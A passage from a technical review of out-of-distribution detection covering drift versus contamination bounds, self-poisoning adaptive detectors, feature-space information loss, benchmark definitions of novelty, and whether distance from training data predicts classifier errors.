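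Assuming a gap between normal and foreign inputs does help. If every foreign input lies more than some known distance $\tau$ from every possible normal input, a developer can flag whatever is farther than $\tau$ from all the training examples. This rule never accepts a foreign input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training data fill in the normal region. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is learnable if the two kinds of input don't overlap and either kind has a sufficiently smooth density, or if the normal inputs have a density and fill a convex region, one without holes or dents. Fang and colleagues show that, for detectors built from ordinary neural networks, detection with non-overlapping inputs is learnable in general only when the number of possible inputs is finite.

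Some benchmarks may satisfy these conditions. Fang and colleagues think a gap is plausible between CIFAR-10 photographs and handwritten digits, but they suspect that CIFAR-10 overlaps with CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes. These conditions all concern where foreign inputs can lie, so meeting them wouldn't show which foreign inputs are faults.

### What an unlabelled stream adds

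A stream can reveal which way the foreign inputs lie, even if nobody labels any of them. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, start with two collections: a clean sample of normal items, with density $p(x)$, and an unlabelled sample from the stream, in which an unknown share $\pi$ has an unknown foreign density $q(x)$. The density of the stream is $m(x) = (1-\pi)\,p(x) + \pi\, q(x)$. Dividing by $p(x)$ gives

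$$\frac{m(x)}{p(x)} = (1-\pi) + \pi\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The left side increases with the likelihood ratio $q/p$, so both rank the inputs in the same order. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, that order is the best. A developer can therefore train an ordinary classifier to distinguish the clean sample from the stream, then use it to separate normal items from foreign ones.

Suppose 5% of the instrument's readings come from $N(2,1)$. Readings near +3 are then 3.7 times as common in the stream as in the clean sample, while readings near −3 are slightly rarer. With enough data, the classifier will learn to flag only high readings, which raises the power from the two-sided test's 0.52 to 0.64. It can also find foreign items where normal ones are common, if enough of them make the stream denser there than the clean sample.

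The method needs more data when foreign items are rare, because Blanchard and colleagues' bound on the loss of power grows in proportion to $1/\pi$. If the stream contains no foreign items, the classifier is trained to separate two samples from the same distribution and does no better than chance. To fix this, they mix a few artificial, evenly spread points into the stream sample. If the stream contains real foreign items, they will outweigh these points. Otherwise, the classifier flags inputs of low density.

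A stream can also change without any unfamiliar items appearing. For example, a factory machine with two normal operating modes might start spending most of its time in one of them. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) points out that a statistic based on whether each item fits a known mode can't detect this. In its experiments, a test that compares whole distributions detected such changes robustly, but its alarms came with no explanation.

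If 5% of the readings are discoveries around +3 and another 5% are faults around −3, readings near either value are about 5.4 times as common as in the clean sample. The readings form two groups, which a distance score would merge into one. But the stream would look the same if the faults were around +3 and the discoveries around −3.

Comparing an unlabeled stream with a clean sample doesn't determine how many items in the stream are foreign. A stream that seems to contain 5% foreign items could contain 10%, half of which look exactly like normal ones. The whole stream could even come from a new source. Blanchard and colleagues therefore count only "proper" novelties, taking the smallest foreign share that can explain the difference between the stream and the clean sample. They can estimate a lower bound on this share from data. They also prove that no useful upper bound holds for every distribution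 unless the set of possible inputs is finite, so an analyst can gather evidence that novelties are present but can't use such a bound to certify that there are none.

### Two worlds with the same stream

The comparison with a clean sample works only if that sample still represents the normal items in the stream. If the normal data can drift, the same change in the stream has two possible explanations. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, uses two hypothetical worlds to work out the consequences of this ambiguity.

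Suppose a detector's cutoff $c$ gives a false-positive rate of $\alpha$ on the old normal data, and the tail is the set of old normal items that score above $c$. In the contamination world, the normal data haven't changed, but a share $\pi$ of the stream now consists of foreign items with exactly the same distribution as the tail. In the drift world, there are no foreign items, and the normal data have become a mixture of $1-\pi$ parts old normal data and $\pi$ parts extra tail.

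Because the two streams have the same distribution, an algorithm given only the old normal data and the unlabelled stream will set its cutoff the same way for both, however long it runs. Timing doesn't distinguish them without a further assumption, because foreign items can become more common at the same rate as items in the tail of a drifting distribution.

Suppose the operator insists on a false-positive rate of at most $\alpha$ even under drift. Let $T(t)$ be the share of tail items that score above a cutoff $t$, where $t$ is at least $c$. The old normal data put a share $\alpha T(t)$ of their items above $t$, so the share of the stream above $t$ is

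$$(1-\pi)\,\alpha T(t) + \pi T(t) = \left[\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)\right] T(t).$$

In the drift world every item is normal, so this is the false-positive rate. Keeping it at or below $\alpha$ requires

$$T(t) \le \frac{\alpha}{\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}.$$

A cutoff below $c$ would flag the entire tail and exceed the limit. In the contamination world, the foreign items are distributed like the tail, so $T(t)$ is the detector's power and the fraction on the right is an upper bound on it.

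With $\alpha = 0.10$ and $\pi = 0.05$, the ceiling is $0.10/0.145$, or 0.69. Counting items gives the same answer. Of 10,000 items in the contamination world, 9,500 are normal and 500 are foreign. The old cutoff flags 950 of the normal ones and all 500 foreign ones, for a total of 1,450. In the drift world, all 1,450 are normal, so the false-positive rate is 14.5%. To get back to 10%, the detector may flag only 1,000 of them, or 69%. If it does the same in the contamination world, it catches about 345 of the 500 foreign items.

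The counting argument also covers rules more complex than a cutoff. If the foreign items resemble the tail in everything the detector measures, any rule that flags 69% of the tail on average also flags 69% of the foreign items on average. At the same false-positive rate, the ceiling is 0.92 when 1% of the stream is foreign and 0.53 when 10% is.

A few labels would remove most of the difficulty. In the contamination world, about a third of the items above the old cutoff are foreign, so someone who inspected ten of them at random would have about a 1.5% chance of finding none. In the drift world, all ten would be normal. With a label for every item, an operator could keep the false-positive rate at 10% in both worlds and catch all the foreign items.

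Balachandran notes that statisticians have long used pairs of indistinguishable worlds, and presents the formula for drift and contamination as new. The ceiling describes a worst case, and foreign items that score well above the tail are easier to catch. An operator who accepts 14.5% false alarms during a drift can also keep the old cutoff and miss nothing. But an operator who wants both a guaranteed false-positive rate and high power needs labels or an assumption that rules out one of the worlds.

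### How a detector poisons itself

Some detectors are designed to adapt to a changing stream by learning from their own flags. One kind stores the items that looked most foreign and raises the score of any new item that resembles them. It adds a fixed share of every batch to the store. If the share is 10% and a batch of 64 contains no foreign items, it still adds seven normal ones. Normal items that resemble those seven will then score higher, so they are more likely to be added too.

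Balachandran measured the damage in 96 settings. Each setting used a network that turns inputs into vectors, one normal collection and one foreign collection. Across the settings, the inputs included photographs, text and scanned documents. Foreign items made up 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of the stream and arrived either at random or in bursts. The basic score was the nearest-neighbour distance, and the target false-positive rate was 10%.

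In bursty streams with at most 10% foreign items, detectors that kept a store of supposed foreign items averaged 0.163 lower AUROC than frozen versions that didn't learn from the stream. More than 90% of the stored items were normal. On some pairs of similar collections, the detector ended up worse than guessing. Its false-positive rate fell toward zero at the same time, so an operator who counted only false alarms might have thought it was improving.

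When Balachandran repeated the experiment with new random seeds, the average loss was 0.114, so its size is uncertain, but 84% of the runs were still harmed. In a separate check on 12 settings, admitting fewer items reduced the average loss but did not eliminate it. The loss was 0.37 when the detector admitted half of each batch and 0.08 when it admitted 5%. In the main experiment, a detector that instead stored apparently normal items lost only 0.026.

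A simple model describes how the store fills up. Let $\rho$ be the share of the store that is really normal, and suppose the next item admitted is normal with probability $u + v\rho$. Here $u$ is the error rate with a clean store, and $v$ measures how much past errors add to it. If $v$ is below 1, the store settles where $\rho = u + v\rho$, which gives

$$\rho^* = \frac{u}{1-v}.$$

For streams with 1% foreign items, the fitted values were $u=0.94$ and $v=0.03$, so the model predicts a store that is 97% normal. With 50% foreign items, the values were 0.02 and 0.90, and the predicted share falls to 20%. Feedback therefore accounts for few of the normal items in the store when foreign items are rare. The detector has to admit something from every batch, and most batches contain nothing foreign, so nearly everything it admits is a mistake from the start. Balachandran's theory also includes a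 tipping point at $v=1$, beyond which any small error rate would eventually fill the store with normal items, but none of the 96 settings reached it in the fits that pooled all contamination levels.

A frozen detector avoids the poisoned store but is exposed to drift. The frozen detectors had an average false-positive rate of 0.194, nearly twice the target, because the normal items in the stream differed from those in the training data. When Balachandran set the cutoff using held-out normal items from the newer data, the rate was 0.100.

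### What the remedies fix

Balachandran proposes a separate remedy for each failure. To protect the store, a gate called WARDEN uses the original score to compare each candidate with a fixed reserve of normal items, without using the store's contents. To be admitted, a candidate must score higher than roughly 99.4% of the reserve. In the main experiments, normal items never made up more than 11.1% of the store, and the average false-positive rate was 0.056.

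The gate doesn't make the detector better at finding foreign items, because it ranks them by the frozen score and so has the same AUROC as the frozen detector. Using the clean store as a second way to flag items added nothing to the median power. That check used half of the allowed false alarms, so the median power was 0.11 lower than if the frozen score had used them all. The experiments gave the gate a reserve of normal items from the same data as the stream. An operator facing drift would need somebody to collect and verify such a reserve, and Balachandran acknowledges that an outdated one would let more normal items into the store.

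To control the frozen detector's false alarms, a procedure called CDC resets the cutoff using the unlabelled stream. It first estimates an upper limit on the share of foreign items. If that limit is 5%, at least 9,500 of every 10,000 items are normal. With a target false-positive rate of 10%, CDC can then flag 950 items, because even if all of them were normal, they would be at most 10% of the normal items. In practice it flags somewhat fewer to allow for sampling error.

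Balachandran tested CDC on 1,695 runs where at most 10% of the items were foreign and the frozen detector's false-positive rate was at least 12%. The new cutoffs brought the rate below the target in every run, to an average of 4.2%. The median detector kept 67% of the power it would have had with a cutoff set on labelled normal data. This is close to the ceiling of 69%, but that ceiling is for worst-case foreign items, which the benchmark's were not, and part of the loss came from the allowance for sampling error.

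The guarantee depends on the upper limit being right. An operator can choose the limit, such as 10%, but this sacrifices some power. CDC can also estimate it from the stream, but the estimate is reliable only if drift affects the scores more than hidden foreign items do, which nobody can check without labels.

The detector can miss foreign items that closely resemble normal ones without violating either guarantee. In another test, Balachandran moved each foreign item's vector toward the nearest normal item in the reserve. After the vectors had moved three quarters of the way, WARDEN's power had fallen from 0.615 to 0.004, while its average false-positive rate stayed below 6%.

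### What temporal detectors rely on

Several recent methods aim to detect foreign images while the normal ones change over time. *Temp-SCONE* (Naiknaware, Singh and colleagues, 2025) penalizes a classifier when its confidence shifts from one period to the next. *T-QPM* (Naiknaware and Sekeh, 2026) combines four scores from CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same feature space. *Theoretical Grounding of Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Reinforcement Learning Optimizer* (Sekeh and Zhang, 2026) adds a correction to each training step that is meant to improve detection in later periods. All three avoid the two-world problem by using labels or assumptions that the stream alone doesn't provide.

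| Method | What it uses in each period | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Temp-SCONE | Labelled normal images, noisy copies of them, and images from foreign classes | Drift is gradual, so confidence should stay steady |
| T-QPM | Labelled normal images, and a caption for every test image | Drift is gradual, and the first period's cutoff stays valid |
| Sekeh and Zhang's optimizer | Normal data, and items that its own energy score marks as foreign | Drift is slow, and better detection goes with better accuracy on shifted normal data |

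Labelled normal images from the current period supply the information missing from the two-world example. Among 1,000 freshly labelled normal items, about 145 would score above the old cutoff in the drift world and about 100 in the contamination world. A method that receives such a sample in every period doesn't have to infer from the stream whether the normal data have drifted.

Methods that assume gradual change can lose their advantage when the data changes abruptly. Naiknaware and colleagues tested Temp-SCONE on photographs from ten successive periods and on American school portraits spanning a century. It classified noisy images more accurately than SCONE, the method it extends, though its advantage in detecting foreign images was mixed. When they then trained it on four unrelated image collections in turn, it did no better than SCONE, and both methods got much worse after the first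 collection.

T-QPM's published results leave its fixed cutoff largely untested. On one collection of photographs from ten periods, with captioned everyday scenes as the foreign images, T-QPM detected 83% of the foreign images in an early period and 79% in a late one, while wrongly flagging 5% of the normal images. An earlier CLIP-based method fell from 58% to 53%. But these figures were calculated by resetting the cutoff in each period so that 95% of the normal test images pass, which requires knowing which images are normal. They don't show how many false alarms the original cutoff would cause after the images have drifted, and such false alarms were the problem with Balachandran's frozen detectors.

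It is also unclear how much T-QPM relies on foreign examples. Naiknaware and Sekeh describe training without OOD labels, and their stated objective has no term for foreign data. But in their comparison of training objectives, the full model includes a term labelled "OOD", and removing that term lowers the model's power from 90% to 83%.

Sekeh and Zhang prove that their optimizer will beat ordinary training both at detecting foreign inputs and at classifying shifted normal ones. Much of this result follows from their assumption that, on average, a change to the model that raises the energy of foreign inputs also reduces its future error on shifted normal inputs. The optimizer has no labels for foreign items, so during training it treats any item above an energy cutoff as foreign. If drift pushes normal items over that cutoff, the optimizer trains the model to reject them.

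## Benchmark experiments on telling kinds of novelty apart

Unlike Sekeh and Zhang's optimizer, an experimenter running a benchmark has labels showing which images are normal and which are foreign. The experimenter can therefore find out whether a detector missed a foreign image because its features lacked the necessary information or because its score discarded that information.

### Information that the features lack

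Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), and it classified about 95% of new pictures correctly. When they tested it on pictures of dogs, the Mahalanobis score detected them with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the dogs' feature vectors lay almost exactly where the cats' did. The network had not learned features that separate cats from dogs, because telling cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require them. A score computed from the feature vectors can't recover that difference, even though it is plain in the pictures.

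Three classes are an extreme case. Li and colleagues tested how much information larger networks lose, using two ResNets and two vision transformers (ViTs) trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their foreign images came from Textures (patterned surfaces), iNaturalist (wild species) and ImageNet-OOD (objects outside the thousand classes). For each network and foreign collection, they trained a linear classifier on feature vectors labelled "normal" or "foreign" and tested it on vectors it hadn't seen.

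They call this classifier the oracle because it learns from labelled foreign images, which a deployed detector never gets. They use it to estimate the best that any feature-based detector could do. On the harder collections, even the oracle confused some foreign images with normal ones. Li and colleagues describe the remaining error, one minus the oracle's AUROC, as irreducible. That is slightly too strong, because a more flexible classifier might find a curved boundary that a linear one misses.

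### Information that the score dilutes

A distance score can also obscure a difference that the features contain, as it did with the shift hidden among 100 numbers. The Mahalanobis score counts every direction in feature space, though most are unrelated to any particular foreign collection.

Li and colleagues measured this loss by using the labels differently. They pooled the normal and foreign feature vectors, found the directions in which the pool varied most, and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the highest AUROC. Using only those directions raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the vision transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

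The selection did not generalize to other foreign images. On one of the transformers, the 32 directions chosen with ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist much worse. Two published scores, relative Mahalanobis and ViM, are designed to discount irrelevant directions using only normal data. On the transformers, they did little better than the ordinary Mahalanobis score, and sometimes worse.

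Like the misplaced bell curve, a worse-fitting model of real images can detect better than a well-fitting one. Using the same features, Li and colleagues moved the covariance of the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis score step by step toward the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. The model fitted normal ImageNet images worse and worse, while its AUROC against ImageNet-OOD kept rising.

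### Ambiguity that looks like novelty

Logit-based scores do not reliably separate uncertainty over several correct labels from uncertainty caused by an unfamiliar class. A photograph of a desk might show a keyboard, a mug and a lamp, though its ImageNet label names only one of them. A good classifier should be uncertain about such a picture, even though the picture is normal. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find ImageNet photographs that deserve several labels, and logit-based scores distinguished these from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

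The networks were as confident about the photographs of striped surfaces in Textures as they were about normal images, so the logit-based scores did no better than chance on those photographs. Across 14 networks and three foreign collections, the maximum softmax probability detected an average of 33.5% of foreign images at a false-positive rate of 5%. Three other logit-based scores each detected less than 40% on average.

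The pattern also appears in language. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model, after training it on the Multi-NLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right 96.3% of the time. With the false-positive rate set at 5%, the logit-based scores flagged 4% to 5% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, which is no better than flagging at random. They flagged 12% to 17% of pairs from QNLI, a dataset based on questions about Wikipedia. The SNLI result is less serious than it looks, because SNLI pairs have the same three possible labels as the training data and an operator may want the model to keep answering them.

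### What benchmarks count as foreign

A missed SNLI pair is a failure only if the operator wants to catch covariate shifts, and benchmarks differ on whether detectors should catch them. Many outside datasets also mix covariate shift with semantic shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* gives the example of Places, a collection of scenes that differs from ImageNet in both content and appearance. Its own benchmark separates the two shifts by testing semantic shift with classes from the larger ImageNet-21K that are absent from the training data, and covariate shift with corrupted photographs and artistic renditions of familiar classes.

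Even when the shifts are separated, researchers must decide which ones a detector should flag. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) counts both as out-of-distribution. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a "full-spectrum" benchmark, which counts covariate-shifted images as normal. Flagging a grainy photograph of a dog is therefore correct on the first benchmark but a false alarm on the second, even though the photograph and its score are the same.

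Detectors that work on a finished classifier aren't well suited to finding small covariate shifts. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) found that, without labels, these detectors performed close to chance on small shifts and improved as the shift grew. A likely reason, which Li and colleagues point to, is that developers design and train classifiers to respond to a grainy photo of a dog as they would to a clear one. The better this works, the less information about the grain remains for a detector to use.

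*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) considers the harder case in which both normal and foreign images have undergone a covariate shift. Its method learns to separate the two groups from the unlabelled stream, much as Blanchard and colleagues did by comparing a stream with a clean sample. The paper reports large improvements over detectors with fixed rules.

### Different shifts with the same scores

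Jaziri and colleagues tested whether scores can tell one kind of foreign image from another. They took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and gave them five kinds of foreign image:

- CIFAR-10 pictures with small changes calculated to fool a classifier
- CIFAR-10 pictures flipped left to right
- CIFAR-10 pictures with a black patch over up to about 20% of the area
- photographs of butterflies
- handwritten digits

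Most detectors separated these images from normal ones fairly well, with average AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.84, but the scores of the five kinds overlapped heavily. Detectors with very different designs ranked the kinds in a similar order, with altered and flipped pictures closest to normal and butterflies and digits further out. With any of these detectors, a high score could come from a butterfly or a digit, and a middling score could come from almost any kind of image.

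Jaziri and colleagues then trained a small neural network to identify the kind of shift from a detector's score. It was right 43% of the time with the energy score and 50% with the Mahalanobis score. Random guessing among five equally common kinds would be right 20% of the time, so the scores carry some information about the kind of shift, mostly because some kinds lie further from the training data than others.

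### How DISC keeps more than one number

Jaziri and colleagues built a detector called DISC to keep the information that is lost in a single score. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. DISC adds a known amount of noise to an input, has the model remove it, and compares the noisy version with the cleaned one. As with reconstruction error, the model tends to make mistakes on images unlike its training data, and different kinds of unfamiliar images lead to different mistakes.

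DISC makes this comparison at several noise levels and in several ways. If $x_\sigma$ is the input with noise of strength $\sigma$ and $D_\sigma(x_\sigma)$ is the cleaned version, the $m$-th comparison is

$$\phi_\sigma^{(m)}(x) = d^{(m)}\big(x_\sigma,\, D_\sigma(x_\sigma)\big).$$

One of the measures $d^{(m)}$ is the squared difference between pixels. Others compare local structure, the internal vectors of a separate image network, texture, and the balance of coarse and fine detail. DISC applies $M$ measures at $N$ noise levels, so it describes each input with $NM$ numbers. Jaziri and colleagues used 20 noise levels for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet.

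They tested this description in three ways. For ordinary detection, they fitted an outlier detector to the descriptions of normal images, which reduces the $NM$ numbers to one. To identify the kind of shift with labels, they trained the small network on labeled examples of each kind. Without labels, they clustered the foreign images. They ran the same tests on other detectors and, as a control, on a list of all the other detectors' scores.

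| Input to the test | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-10: kind named, with labels | CIFAR-10: kind named, by clustering | ImageNet: AUROC | ImageNet: kind named, with labels | ImageNet: kind named, by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.82 | 43% | 42% | 0.51 | 23% | 23% |
| Mahalanobis score | 0.84 | 50% | 49% | 0.64 | 19% | 19% |
| All the other scores together | not tested | 71% | 49% | not tested | 34% | 23% |
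| DISC | 0.83 | 71% | 51% | 0.74 | 62% | 48% |

On CIFAR-10, the control does almost as well as DISC. Most of the improvement there seems to come from keeping several numbers, with the diffusion model adding little. On ImageNet, DISC is far ahead, but the other detectors could barely detect the foreign images at all. In about 85% of pairs, the CIFAR-10 photograph got a more normal energy score than the ImageNet one. Jaziri and colleagues shrank the ImageNet images to 64 pixels a side, which may have weakened detectors built on a classifier that normally takes larger pictures.

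Tests that removed parts of DISC suggest that the variety of measures matters more than the number of noise levels. On ImageNet, DISC classified 61% of the images correctly with all its measures and noise levels, 57% with only the best single noise level, and 39% with only the squared pixel difference. DISC also takes more computation than a single score, because the diffusion model has to process each input repeatedly.

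A network trained to name the kind of shift needs labelled examples of every kind that the operator wants to recognize. If it has no examples of fog on the lens, it will label a foggy picture as whichever known kind it most resembles, such as a butterfly or a digit. Clustering doesn't need labelled examples, but Jaziri and colleagues gave the method the number of kinds. They also used the true labels to match each group to a kind when they calculated the method's accuracy. Outside a benchmark, somebody would have to look at members of each group to find out what it contains.

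The kinds of novelty in these tests were particular alterations or image collections. Jaziri and colleagues hope that recognizing them will help operators decide whether to clean an input, discard it or retrain on it. To decide, operators would still need to know what each kind of shift means in their setting.

### Two feature spaces instead of labels

A designer can sometimes separate two kinds of novelty without any foreign examples. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers trained on a single type of picture, such as microscope images of colon tissue, satellite photographs or playing cards. They held out a third of the classes to serve as foreign images of the same type, and took other foreign images from unrelated collections.

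The classifiers were surprisingly bad at detecting unrelated pictures. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the colon-tissue classifier's top probability flagged only 4% of the photographs in Textures. Every training image was a microscope picture, so recognizing microscope pictures never helped the network choose a class, and training did little to make it retain that information. By contrast, a nearest-neighbour score in the feature space of DINOv2, a general-purpose image network not trained on the colon images, flagged nearly all unrelated pictures but few images from new classes of the same type.

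Yang, Kar and colleagues therefore used both spaces in turn. A filter first checks whether an input lies close to the training images in DINOv2's feature space. If it does, a second detector examines it in the classifier's own feature space. The table gives average power over ten collections at a 5% false-positive rate, with nearest-neighbour scores throughout.

| Feature space | New classes, same type of picture | Unrelated pictures |
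|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 only | 20.3% | 99.1% |
| Trained classifier only | 35.6% | 74.2% |
| DINOv2 filter, then trained classifier | 35.7% | 97.5% |

An operator can tell whether an input was an unrelated picture or an unfamiliar example of the usual type by recording which stage flagged it. The designer supplied that distinction by choosing the two spaces. The filter also depends on reasonably uniform training images. An eleventh collection, of rocks, contained outliers such as a marble countertop, which made the filter so permissive that the two-stage detector missed 52.5% of unrelated pictures. On the other ten collections, the detector still missed nearly two thirds of the new classes.

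### Larger networks

DINOv2's success suggests that a network trained on enough varied data might not need special treatment, and scale does help. Using a network's top probability as the score, Li and colleagues flagged 23% of ImageNet-OOD images with a ResNet-50 and 44% with the largest DINOv2 network, both at a false-positive rate of 5%. Across 54 networks, higher accuracy on ImageNet generally went with better detection.

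But even for the largest network they tested, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95, which left an error of more than 5% that they call irreducible. The best of six ordinary scores was always below the oracle, and using foreign examples to choose the relevant directions again closed much of the gap. A larger network may therefore contain more of the needed information without making it any clearer which directions hold it.

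Some of the apparent benefit comes from a change in which classes are new to the network. Networks trained first on ImageNet-21K and then on ImageNet-1k were much better than similar networks at detecting ImageNet-OOD images, though their accuracy was almost the same. ImageNet-OOD is drawn from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had probably already been trained on its classes.

More data of the usual kind can worsen detectors that measure how far equally plausible models disagree. Li and colleagues trained a probabilistic classifier on airplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training examples, the plausible models became more alike and detection got worse. With unlimited normal data the disagreement would vanish, even though foreign images would still be just as different from the normal ones.

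### Training on examples of foreign images

If detectors lack foreign examples, an obvious remedy is to provide some. In outlier exposure, a developer trains the classifier to label normal images correctly and to give every class the same probability on a collection of outliers. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{normal}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\ell(f(x'), u)\big],$$

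where $\ell$ penalizes wrong probabilities, $u$ is the uniform distribution over the classes, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on outliers.

Outlier exposure works extremely well on the usual small benchmarks. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* found almost perfect detection with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, but the method performed much worse on the paper's large-scale benchmark. The paper attributes much of the earlier success to similarity between the training and test outliers, which lay close together in feature space. For a collection as varied as ImageNet, training outliers that covered the possible shifts were hard to find.

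Li and colleagues ran a similar test on CIFAR-10. Outlier exposure improved detection of most datasets with new classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also made the classifier worse on normal images and cut its accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10%. Outlier exposure had trained the network to make low-confidence predictions on unfamiliar-looking pictures, including ones it could otherwise have classified.

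A related proposal is to add an "other" class, so that a classifier for cats and dogs doesn't have to label an airplane as one of them. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network then put bottles and cans in the "other" class, but it often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. It had learned a class based on what cups and skyscrapers have in common, which is much narrower than everything except keyboards and porcupines.

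Both methods work best when the foreign inputs resemble the training outliers, and someone looking for discoveries usually doesn't have examples of them.

### Hybrids and angles

Feature-based and logit-based scores sometimes fail on different images, so combining them could help. Li and colleagues put a Mahalanobis score and the maximum softmax probability on a common scale and added them. The sum did better than either score alone on Textures for some networks, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, a more elaborate hybrid, was also inconsistent. Neither method can separate foreign images from normal ones when they have the same feature vectors, because the network computes its logits from those vectors.

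Angles sound more promising, because an angle describes a direction. Demirel, Fumero and Locatello (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles*, start from the boundaries between classes in feature space. They take an input's feature vector $z$ and find $z_{db}$, the nearest point on the boundary between the predicted class $y$ and another class $y'$. They then measure the angle between the two points as seen from $\mu$, the mean of all normal feature vectors:

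$$\theta_{y,y'}(z) = \arccos \frac{\langle z-\mu,\; z_{db}-\mu\rangle}{\lVert z-\mu\rVert\,\lVert z_{db}-\mu\rVert}.$$

Normal inputs tend to lie well inside a class and have large angles. Foreign ones tend to have smaller angles.

The angle measures how far a point would have to turn to reach the boundary, but not which way the point lies from the mean. In two dimensions, with the mean at the origin and the vertical axis as the boundary, the nearest boundary point to (3, 1) is (0, 1), and the angle between them is 71.6°. The points (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1) all have the same angle, and so does (30, 10), which is ten times as far from the mean.

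With 1,000 classes, every input has 999 such angles, and together they would give some information about where it lies. Demirel and colleagues keep only the largest, which works well for the yes-or-no task. On one ImageNet network, using the largest angle flagged 75% of foreign images at a false-positive rate of 5%, compared with 67% for the average angle and 21% for the smallest. But the result is again a single number, and inputs near different classes can share it.

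Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, discard less information. For each class other than the predicted one, they search for a nearby feature vector that the network would assign to that class. The score is the average distance to these vectors, with each distance divided by the input's distance from the training mean. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the score averages 99 distances, but the method also keeps the vectors. An operator can use them to see what change would have made the network predict a different class. The vectors give a direction in feature space relative to the classes the network was trained on, but they don't show whether the input is a mistake.

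### How the methods rank now

No score is best in every setting. Demirel and colleagues compared 13 scores on nine ImageNet networks, using scenes, textures and wildlife as foreign images. Their angle score had the highest average power, at 61.7% against 58.5% for the runner-up. In their table, it ranked first on four networks, although they report five in the text, and fifth on two others. When the foreign classes closely resembled the normal ones, no method was clearly best.

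The same instability appears within a single method. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the better version of Stoica and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 0.99 on house numbers, compared with 0.92 for the maximum softmax probability, a much simpler score. On photographs of places, the detector had an AUROC of 0.87 and the simpler score had 0.89.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) looked for a pattern in such results by comparing 22 detection scores on four collections of small images. They used CLIP's feature space to sort the out-of-distribution collections into near, middle and far. On a convolutional network, energy and the largest logit did best on near collections. On far ones, most of the best scores used distances to class boundaries, similarity to class means or nearest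 neighbours.

The scores ranked differently on vision transformers. No family of scores was clearly best on near collections, while scores that measure how much of a feature vector a simplified model fails to reconstruct did best on the middle and far ones. An earlier comparison by Krumpl and colleagues, which Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite, found no score that was best overall, even among 56 networks with the same architecture but different training. The best score therefore depends on both the network and the foreign images, and an operator knows only the network in advance.

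Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured eight geometric properties of a trained network, such as how tightly each class clusters, and used them to predict a shortlist of about eight good scores without any foreign data. They fitted the predictor on one type of convolutional network and tested it on another. The gap between the best score on the shortlist and the best available score was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest fixed choice. Finding the best score on the shortlist would still require foreign examples. On 47 ImageNet networks, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well.

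## Experiments on whether distance predicts error

Someone who uses a classifier usually cares more about whether its answer is right than about where the input came from. The classifier can be right or wrong on inputs both near to and far from its training data. A novelty detector separates near inputs from far ones, so it protects the user only to the extent that wrong answers are more common among far inputs.

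*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the cases with a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on photographs brightened by increasing factors. The network still recognized one cat at the highest brightness, which is far from the training data and right, but misread an unaltered photograph of a frog, which is near and wrong. It classified 93.7% of the unaltered photographs correctly, and 55.2% of those brightened by a factor of 3. With 10,000 photographs of each kind, the cases would divide as follows.

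| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs (near) | 9,370 | 630 |
| Brightened photographs (far) | 5,520 | 4,480 |

A perfect OOD detector would flag every brightened photograph and no unaltered one, giving it an AUROC of 1. It would catch 4,480 of the 5,110 wrong answers, or 88%, but more than half of the answers it rejected would be right.

### Judging monitors by the errors they catch

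Guérin and colleagues argue that developers should judge a monitor, a component that rejects unsafe predictions in a running system, by the wrong predictions it catches. They call this task out-of-model-scope detection. The scope of a classifier $f$ is the set of inputs it gets right,

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer, and an ideal monitor flags everything outside it. The scope belongs to one particular network. If a developer retrains the network, some inputs will move in or out of scope, though none of them has become any more or less foreign to the training data.

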